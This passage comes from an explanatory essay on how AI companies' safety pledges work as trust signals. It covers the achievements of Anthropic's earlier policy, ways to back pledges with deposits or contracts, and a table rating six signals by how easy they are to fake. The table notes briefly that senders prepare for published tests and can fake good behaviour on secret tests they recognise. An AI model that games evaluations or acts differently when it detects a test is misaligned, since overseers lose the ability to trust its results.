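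Mowshowitz also credits the earlier policy with some achievements. Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards it had planned for more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar policies. Lawmakers in California and New York used the idea in their AI laws, which shows that a pledge can be a weak signal and still become a model for enforced rules.

Receivers can make pledges more informative by attaching consequences to them. A customer could write the pledge into a contract, require a year's notice of any change, or ask for a deposit. In the worked example, suppose a deposit reduces the share of untrustworthy senders who make the pledge from 90% to 20%, while 90% of trustworthy senders still make it, at a cost of 1 each. The pledge would then be worth 3.18, almost as much as the audit.

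Customers should also be careful about how they react to a withdrawn pledge. Anthropic announced the change, so everyone could take it into account. If customers punish companies more for openly withdrawing a promise than for quietly breaking one, companies will learn to leave their promises on the website and stop keeping them.

### Six signals compared

The ratings below are judgements about typical cases. They would change for senders with unusual means or receivers who check less carefully.

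| Signal | How easy it is to fake | Burden on honest senders | Likely effect of requiring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Very easy | Almost none | Nearly everyone makes it, in words that are easy to satisfy or revise |
| Expensive feature or polished documentation | Easy for a mimic with money | High, especially for small firms | Rich senders buy it, and some small honest firms drop out |
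| Score on a published test | Fairly easy | Low | Senders prepare for the test itself and publish their best result |
| Score on a secret test with new cases | Hard for ability, easier for good behaviour | Low to moderate, and some good senders fail by chance | It stays informative while the cases are new and senders can't recognise the test |
| Audit by an assigned auditor, with rechecks | Hard | Moderate | It stays informative while the rechecks continue and auditors don't collude with senders |
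| Deposit that the sender loses for a breach | Hard if breaches usually come to light, otherwise easy | Lost interest, and the risk of losing the deposit by mistake | Senders try harder to hide breaches and argue about what counts as one |
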